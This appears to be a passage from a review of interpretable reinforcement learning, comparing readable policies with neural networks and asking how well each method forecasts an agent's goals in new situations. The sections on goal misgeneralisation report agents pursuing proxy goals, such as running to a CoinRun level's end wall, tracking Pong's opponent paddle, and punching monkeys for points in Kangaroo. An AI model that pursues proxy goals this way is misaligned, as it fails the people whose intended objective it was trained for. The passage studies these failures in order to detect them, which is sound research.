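The readable policy almost matched the large network on Walker and beat it on Hopper, but earned only about 62% as much reward on Ant and HalfCheetah. On HalfCheetah, the gap between the large and small networks is more than half as big as the gap between the large network and the readable policy, so much of the loss comes from size. We can't avoid that loss by using 70,000 weights, because a policy that large would be unreadable even if every formula in it were linear.

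The Swimmer scores are low for every method. On an earlier version of the task, Ringer and Tokic started from a network that scored 355, and the tree they copied from it also scored 355. The poor result in the table is therefore probably due more to the training algorithm than to the readable form.

Trees lost more on the walking robots. Ringer and Tokic's tree scored 5,023 on HalfCheetah, where its network scored 8,898, and 1,815 on Walker, where the network scored 3,917. They attribute the gap to the tree's limit of 1,024 leaves. Each leaf of such a tree gives one fixed action, while a linear formula can vary the force on a joint smoothly, so a tree needs many leaves to imitate even a simple formula.

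### Inputs that people prepared

Some of the best results for readable policies come from tasks that people had already simplified. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, the agent decides each year what work to do on a bridge's steel girders. It has to keep down the total of repair bills and the expected cost of failures. The network's average cost was 1,541 units for each foot of girder. A tree with a single question cost 1,594, or 3.5% more. It orders a repair if

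5.72 × (share of steel in the best condition) − 0.663 × (share in the second-best) − 3.88 ≤ 0

and otherwise orders cheaper maintenance. The network and the tree both received only four numbers, the shares of steel in each of four conditions. On a real bridge, inspectors would have to look at the girders and supply those numbers.

A highway agency can add its own rules to such a tree. When the researchers added a rule requiring major rehabilitation if more than 10% of the steel is in the worst condition, the average cost in a new test fell from 1,591 to 1,561. An agency could also apply this rule before consulting a network, but the tree lets the agency see which decisions the rule would replace.

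Even a single question in the tree is easy to misread. The tree selects a repair whenever the share of steel in the best condition is below about 70%, almost regardless of the rest. According to the paper's commentary, however, maintenance may be enough if more of the steel is in the best condition than in the second-best. For a bridge with 60% in the best condition and 30% in the second-best, the formula gives 3.43 − 0.20 − 3.88 = −0.65, so the tree selects a repair.

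Factory scheduling is another task with prepared inputs. In *Scheduling That Speaks*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) wrote policies as short programs that decide the order in which machines process jobs. Each program takes five summary measures, such as the share of machines that are free, and uses them to pick one of five established rules of thumb, such as doing the shortest operation first. A network given the same measures and rules did worse. With 100 jobs and 20 machines, its schedules took 7.1% longer than the best known schedules, while the program's took 1.0% longer.

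The programs and the network had both trained for 10,000 episodes, but programs trained for only 100 still beat the fully trained network on all 16 sets of problems. Hu and colleagues explain that the reward arrives only when the whole schedule is finished, which makes it hard for the network to learn how good an intermediate situation is. Their search for programs avoids this problem because it uses only the final result.

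But networks don't have to work under those restrictions, and a neural scheduler that samples complete schedules beat the programs on 12 of the 16 sets. The comparison with equal inputs isolates the effect of the readable form, but an engineer choosing a system also has to consider networks that take the raw problem as input.

### Games from object lists and from pixels

The work of preparing inputs is easier to see in games. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) gave their readable Atari policies a list of the objects on the screen instead of the pixels. Across all their tasks, they copied expert networks into about 40,000 small policies, including trees, linear formulas and small networks.

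Some of these policies solved Pong, where the list has 20 numbers, and trees gave the best combination of score and readability. None solved the submarine game Seaquest, where the list has 180 numbers. Small networks failed there too, so the result shows a limit of small copied policies in general. The score that counts as solving a task can also be low. Kohler and colleagues set it at 3,000 for HalfCheetah, about a quarter of the large network's score in the robot comparison.

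For a small battle in StarCraft II, Silva and colleagues replaced the screen with 37 prepared numbers and the mouse with ten commands. The hardened tree scored 4.2 and the network 6.6. In simulations like this one, the game program can supply exact positions. A robot with a camera would need a separate network to find the objects, and someone reading the tree could not see that network's mistakes.

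*AXIOM* (2025) describes an active inference agent that starts from pixels and still has an explicit world model. The agent has four parts. The first groups pixels into objects by colour and position, and the second sorts the objects into types. The third learns a shared library of motions, such as falling and bouncing. The fourth learns which combinations of objects, distances and actions change an object's motion or bring reward. After 10,000 steps of practice, the agent outperformed deep reinforcement learning agents on a set of ten games.

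An explicit model can therefore be an advantage when practice is limited. But the researchers designed the games along with the agent. Every object has a single colour, moves smoothly and seldom interacts with others, which suits the assumptions built into the agent. In most games, the agent also did better when the researchers set the distance at which objects affect each other than when it had to learn that distance. They have not tried the agent on complicated control tasks. A deep network might also overtake *AXIOM* with more practice, since ten thousand steps is very little for a deep network and the robot policies above had a hundred times as many.

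### Fifteen people and three policies

Silva and colleagues also tested whether people could use their policies. In an online questionnaire, 15 participants each received three CartPole policies: a hardened tree, a hardened list of if-then rules, and a network. For each one, they worked out what it would do in five sample states, then rated how easy it was to understand and use. The researchers also timed the participants.

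Silva and colleagues had made the network far simpler than a real one to spare the participants frustration, limiting its weights to two possible values and removing its activation functions. The participants still rated the tree and the rule list much higher than the network and finished faster with them. The test statistic for the times was 26. The maximum, 30, would mean that the three policies came in the same order of speed for all 15 people. Afterwards, the participants saw the full network and consistently said they would have given up on it.

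The study shows that people find a small tree quicker and more pleasant to work through than even a simplified network. It reports ratings and times, but not how often participants predicted the right action. Participants had the policy in front of them, so the task tested whether they could follow instructions, not whether they could say what the policy was trying to achieve or what it assumed about the pole.

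It is possible to follow every step of a policy without noticing what it does. For the car in the valley, Kohler and colleagues print a policy that computes three scores and takes the action with the highest:

push left: 0.969 × position − 30.830 × speed + 0.575

do nothing: −0.205 × position + 22.592 × speed − 0.63

push right: −0.763 × position + 8.237 × speed + 0.054

Suppose the car is at position −0.5. If it is moving right at 0.01, the scores are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the policy pushes right. If it is moving left at the same speed, they are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so the policy pushes left. Roughly, the policy pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, which makes it swing higher each time. A reader could calculate a hundred actions correctly without noticing this pattern.

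Experts can make mistakes too. Vincze and colleagues explained all eight sub-policies for the two-jointed arm. Some of these push the arm away from its target, and the researchers suggest that one of them builds up momentum for later steps. This guess about the arm's motion is plausible, but the formulas alone cannot confirm it. For another sub-policy, two coefficients have opposite signs in the printed equation and the chart of its weights, and the explanation is based on the equation.

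People can also learn things from a readable policy that they can't learn from its score. Silva and colleagues trained drones to track two wildfires, and anyone can see from the decision tree that their best readable policy never flies south or east. This works because the simulated fires always spread from south-east to north-west.

### Measuring readability without readers

User studies are slow and expensive, so researchers often count the nodes in a tree instead. Kohler and colleagues object that each decision uses only some of the nodes. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves has 1,023 tests, but a single decision uses only ten of them.

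They also criticise comparing policies by how long a computer takes to prove something about them. Bastani and colleagues found that trees were faster to verify than networks, but trees and networks need very different verification software, so the times may reflect the software as much as the policies.

Kohler and colleagues propose using the time a computer needs to choose one action to estimate the effort of tracing a single decision, and the program's size in bytes to estimate the effort of reading all of it. To make the comparison fair, they rewrite every policy as plain Python, with each calculation written out, and run them all on the same type of processor. Without the rewrite, policies of the same type took about the same time to choose an action, whatever their size.

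Trees were more readable than networks by the first measure, as earlier user studies had found, but by the second, a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Which type is easier to read therefore depends on whether someone wants to check one decision or understand the whole policy. Networks that scored as less readable also took longer to verify, which Kohler and colleagues treat as support for the measures.

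Both measures leave out much of what makes a program hard for a person to read. Most people find it harder to multiply two decimals than to compare them, but a processor does both about equally easily. The printed program for the car policy calls the position "s[0]". Renaming it "position" would help a reader, but it would also make the program larger, and so less readable by the second measure. Neither measure depends on whether the inputs mean anything to people.

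### How large a tree can grow

A tree's size may not reflect how complicated the task is. When Ringer and Tokic allowed up to 1,024 leaves, even the CartPole tree grew far larger than it needed to be. They then pruned their trees by removing the nodes the policy used least, putting them back if the score fell too far. The CartPole tree shrank to six leaves and performed as well as it had with eight.

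The version of the spacecraft task with continuous engine control shows how uneven the trade can be:

| Leaves | Average score | Share of the network's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 237 | 90% |
| 654 | 219 | 83% |
| 126 | 164 | 62% |
| 32 | 206 | 78% |
| 29 | 185 | 70% |

The tree with 32 leaves did better than the one with 126, although scores varied so much between episodes that some of the difference may be chance. If the smaller tree is balanced, it has 31 tests in total, which would fit on a page, and each decision uses five of them.

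Researchers are still mostly guessing how large a policy can get before people lose track of it. Hu and colleagues limited their programs to a depth of four because large programs are hard to understand, and took the figure from earlier work on programs. Each of their conditions weights five measurements, so following a path through four conditions could take 20 multiplications, far more work than answering four yes-or-no questions about single measurements. Ringer and Tokic accept that the number of leaves is also an imperfect measure of how readable a tree is. A large tree based on familiar things may be easier to read than a small one based on unfamiliar things, and they call for user studies to test this.

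The limit on readability also depends on what the reader wants to know. To predict a whole landing, a person would have to apply even a small decision tree at every step and work out how the craft moves between steps. Kohler and colleagues note that people may have to read a policy many times before an episode ends, and suggest that future measures cover whole episodes.

### A fairer comparison

To measure how much readability alone reduces performance, researchers would have to give the network and the readable policy the same inputs. If the readable policy receives a list of objects, the network should too. If the task starts from pixels, both should use the same object detector, and the results should include the detector's errors. A second network, given the raw pixels, would show how much performance the engineer gives up by insisting on a readable policy.

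The training budgets should match as well. A tree copied from a network benefits from all of that network's training, and a program written by a language model benefits from the text the model was trained on. Vincze and colleagues come closest to a fair test, because their readable policy and their SAC networks used the same algorithm, settings and number of steps. But settings that suit one kind of policy may work poorly for another, so each should get the same amount of tuning. Researchers should also report scores at several budgets, since a method that leads after 10,000 steps may trail after a million.

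A test of understanding should measure whether readers correctly predict the agent's actions. One group could study the policy, another could watch recordings of the agent, and a third could see plans that probes decoded from a network. If the people who only watched did as well as those who read the policy, reading it would not have helped. The test should include states where the policy acts unexpectedly, because anyone can guess that a pole falling to the right needs a push to the right.

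A reader could predict a policy's actions correctly without knowing why it takes them. Researchers could test whether readers of the bridge rule understand the reasons for it by telling them that steel now decays faster, or that a collapse now costs more, and asking whether the rule is still a good one.

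## How well each approach predicts what a policy will pursue in new situations

Knowing what a policy believes and prefers should let us predict what it will do in situations it wasn't trained on, so we can judge each approach by its predictions. These predictions matter most in cases of goal misgeneralisation, because a policy that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than one that acts incompetently.

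### Two goals with the same score

Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun levels in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin, which also ended the episode. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

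The training reward could not have ruled this out. In the training levels, any sequence of actions earns the same whether the policy gets a reward of 10 for touching the coin or for reaching the end of the level. An algorithm such as REINFORCE uses the reward only to compute returns, so it would make the same changes to the weights in either case. Which goal the policy acquires then depends on other things, such as which features the network learns most easily. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce goal misgeneralisation.

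Langosco and colleagues found other versions of the problem in mazes. They trained one agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. They rewarded another agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

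To distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence, researchers compared two explanations of an agent's path through a small grid. Either the agent was heading for some square, or it was following an arbitrary rule with no goal. The goal-directed explanation had a probability of 99.99% for an agent that walked reliably to where the goal used to be, and 7% for one that had memorised a route and got lost when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

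The obvious remedy is to include training levels where the two goals require different behavior. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the CoinRun levels greatly reduced the failure. But a designer has to think of moving the coin, and rare exceptions may have too little influence. If the coin is away from the wall in 1% of levels, and a policy that runs to the wall always misses it there, the policy loses only 0.1 points per level on average. Imperfect training may never correct such a small loss.

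*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training policies to minimise worst-case regret instead. Regret is the gap between a policy's reward and the best policy's reward, which is the full 10 points in the levels with a moved coin. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training gets close to the highest average reward, but not when it gets close to the smallest worst-case regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary randomised training, although they did not always find the policy the theory requires.

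### Forecasting a goal from the training history

A policy's training history can help predict its goal even if no one has inspected the network. Brown and Young trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes (*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, May 2026). Twelve agents learned one object each, such as a red cross, and copies of these then trained on a second object, which gave 96 more agents. Brown and Young put every agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first, over 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. Some pairs included a colour or shape that had never been part of a goal.

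The agents' choices between two objects were mostly consistent, even though their training did not specify how to choose. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, much as chess ratings score players. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. Agents also kept old preferences after new training. One trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew stronger, and the preference for the new feature grew less. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the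 red cross.

Brown and Young's forecasting method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates the training on those. The ten numbers determine a value for each colour and shape, and an object's value *v* is the sum of the two. A simulated agent alone with an object reaches it with probability e^*v*/(1 + e^*v*). For a stage with one object, the simulation adjusts the ten numbers to raise

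probability of reaching the goal + τ × entropy of that probability

which is highest when the goal's value is 1/τ. The entropy term stops the probability from rising all the way to 1. A table of numbers fitted to the real agents' choices sets how quickly each feature gains value and how much of the gain spills over to other features.

With the fitted numbers, 1/τ is about 1.43, which corresponds to reaching the goal 81% of the time. Working through the formulas gives these values:

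| Training | Value of red | Value of the cross shape |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.11 | −0.27 |
| Red cross | −0.19 | 1.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.15 | 0.28 |

In the first two rows, the cross shape gains about twice as much as the colour. The last row shows why an old goal can limit how much the agent learns about a new one. After training on the red diamond, the agent already values a red cross at −0.04 instead of −1.38, so only about half as much is left to learn in the second stage.

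Brown and Young fitted the method on 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. They measured its loss, which is zero if the forecast probabilities match the observed frequencies exactly. One test held back a quarter of the training histories. A harder test fitted the method on agents with one stage of training and forecast the choices of agents with two:

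| Method | Held-back histories | From one stage to two |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Same, ignoring the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Same, using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The forecasts are good, considering that even fitting one value per feature directly to each agent's choices left a loss of 0.125. Knowing the earlier stage helped much more than knowing the order. In 87.7% of clear cases, the method also picked the object that the agent reached more often, but this was on the data used for fitting. The figure fell to 79.0% when Brown and Young ignored how often the agent reached neither object.

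The held-back agents faced the same pairs of objects as the others, so these tests cover new histories more than new situations. All the agents had the same network design and training algorithm, and each history was run only once. Someone also has to list the relevant features in advance, and a list of colours and shapes would leave out the right-hand end of a CoinRun level. The values also don't separate preferences from beliefs. An agent that heads for a blue cross may want crosses, or it may want the reward and expect anything cross-shaped to bring it.

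### Watching the wrong paddle

In the video game Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Trained networks play it very well. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most influence a network's output, mark the ball and both paddles. A person would probably conclude that the networks track the ball and aim past the opponent.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that this conclusion was wrong. Their own agent received a list of objects and computed relations between them, such as distances and speeds. They trained a small network to act on these relations and used VIPER to copy it into a decision tree. In one ordinary position, the tree's decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball.

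This works because the game's opponent follows the ball. Delfosse and colleagues sampled positions from 100,000 frames and found a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. The ball also flickers, which may make the paddle the more reliable guide. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, both their agent and the ordinary networks did no better than random play.

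They then removed the opponent from the agent's inputs. The resulting agent scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for the agent that could see the opponent, and it could also play when the opponent was invisible. The shortcut therefore gave almost no advantage in ordinary Pong.

Failure against an invisible opponent is weak evidence about the ordinary networks, because a missing paddle also makes the picture unfamiliar. A better test keeps both paddles on the screen but makes the opponent stand still after it returns the ball. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) ran this test on networks trained with several algorithms in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. A network trained with DQN, a standard algorithm, scored 19 out of a possible 21 points against the usual opponent and −15 against the one that stood still.

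Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues describe the shortcut as a misaligned goal, but it could just as well be a mistaken belief. An agent that wants to return the ball and takes the opponent's paddle as evidence of the ball's height would fail in the same way as an agent whose goal is to stay level with that paddle. The tree contains only the comparison between the paddles, so it doesn't show which explanation is right, but reading it was enough to predict and repair the failure.

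### Easier games and lower scores

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues made similar changes to other Atari games, choosing mainly ones that should make a game easier or leave it about as hard. These are some of the scores before and after the change, for agents trained with three algorithms:

| Game | Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stands still after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
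| Freeway | All the cars stop | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or falling coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |

About 130 non-professional players also took part. Each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a changed version. Their average scores were higher on the changed version in 13 of the games, but even IMPALA, which was the most robust to the changes of the ordinary networks, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15.

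The scores fell for different reasons. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captured joey, but punching monkeys earns more points, and Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found that agents tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys. Their preference matched the reward, which did not match the purpose of the game. In Breakout, a change of colour probably stopped the networks from recognising the paddle and ball. A low score shows that something failed to carry over, but an engineer needs more evidence to tell whether it was a preference, a belief or the ability to recognise objects.

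Readable policies did better here. The decision trees with object inputs lost less than 30% of their performance in 9 of the 15 games, partly because a list of objects hardly changes when the colours do. Most changes to how a game worked still hurt them badly. A person could have read these trees beforehand, but Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues did not test whether readers could predict which changes would hurt performance.

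### What each approach would forecast for CoinRun

If the CoinRun policy were a small decision tree, an engineer could read its tests before anyone moved the coin and see whether it measured the distance to the coin or to the end wall. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* describes a real example, in which an agent trained in a grid with the goal always at the top right and the lava always in the same place. The tree solved that layout, but a reader could see that it had not learned to look for the goal. Retraining with varied layouts produced a tree that solved those as well and was still readable.

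The forecast depends on the inputs being named correctly. In the training levels, an object detector could learn to report a coin wherever the end wall appears, and nobody would notice. The tree would then appear to head for the coin, and the engineer would wrongly expect it to follow the coin if the coin were moved.

If an agent has an explicit preference for coins, the engineer knows its goal before training starts but still has to check its beliefs about where coins are. Its world model was trained only on levels with the coin at the end, so it may predict a coin there regardless of what is on the screen. The agent would then run past the real coin, as the network did. If the agent keeps learning, finding no coin at the end should eventually correct the prediction.

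Someone who reads the network might start with the critic, the part that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high values to positions at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin, and the highest value just before the wall. Someone relying on the critic would therefore predict that the agent wants to be next to the wall.

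They then made the wall permeable. All 114 times that an agent reached it, the agent kept moving right through it, even though the critic's estimate was higher back at the wall. The critic's estimates had correctly shown that the coin didn't matter, but the policy had learned a different goal, to move right. Examining the policy itself avoids confusing the two but can still miss part of a goal. For example, real cheese attracted the maze-solving agent more strongly than edits to the 11 channels that researchers had found.

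An engineer could find out in a few minutes whether the agent pursues the coin by moving it and watching what the agent does. Such a behavioural test is the easiest and most direct of these methods when someone has thought of the right change. But moving the coin does not distinguish an agent that wants to reach the wall from one that wants to move right, and the engineer would need the permeable wall to tell them apart. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes limits to predicting decisions in new conditions from past behaviour. Knowing how the agent models the world would help show which choices it considers best, but only if its goal is also known.

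An engineer can therefore combine the approaches, first using a tree, a critic or a training history to identify features the policy might be following, then building environments in which those features are no longer correlated. The researchers who made the discovery in Pong worked in this order, using the comparison in the tree to decide which object to hide.

### A contest with sealed predictions

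These examples don't show which approach forecasts best, because each involves a different policy and a test chosen by the researchers themselves. A fair comparison would need organisers who train the policies, design the new environments and keep those environments secret until every team has submitted its forecasts. Some of the policies would need to generalise correctly, so that no team could win by always predicting failure.

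Several teams could predict what the same networks will pursue in new situations. One would inspect activations and weights, another would train a decision tree to imitate each network and read the tree, a third would test the networks in environments it designed, and a fourth would see only the training history. A team that builds agents from explicit beliefs and preferences would have to train its own agents on the same tasks, because an ordinary network has no separate preference that the team could read. Because an agent that hardly moves is easy to predict, the organisers should also report how well those agents perform.

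Each team would give a probability for every outcome, such as reaching the coin, reaching the wall or reaching neither. The organisers could score each forecast by −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the team gave to what happened, and the team with the lowest total would win. If the agent goes to the wall, a team that gave this a probability of 0.9 scores 0.11 and a team that gave it 0.1 scores 2.30. People who had only watched recordings from training should also compete, as a baseline.

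Another round could test whether the teams had separated beliefs from preferences. The organisers would freeze the weights of an agent with a memory, show it several coins in unusual places, and ask the teams for new forecasts. The agent's beliefs about where coins are could still change through its activations, but the preferences set by its weights would stay the same. A team that had mistaken a false belief for a preference would expect the agent to keep running to the wall.

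None of these studies directly compared how well the different approaches predict what a policy will pursue in new situations. Brown and Young came closest by forecasting the choices of agents whose data they had held back, but they compared only variants of their own method and simple baselines. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues interpreted the policy before testing their interpretation, but they used only a few games and had no rival forecast. Mini and colleagues predicted most of the maze agent's choices from the layout of the maze alone. A method that interprets the network should have to beat a simple baseline like that one before anyone claims it improves forecasts.
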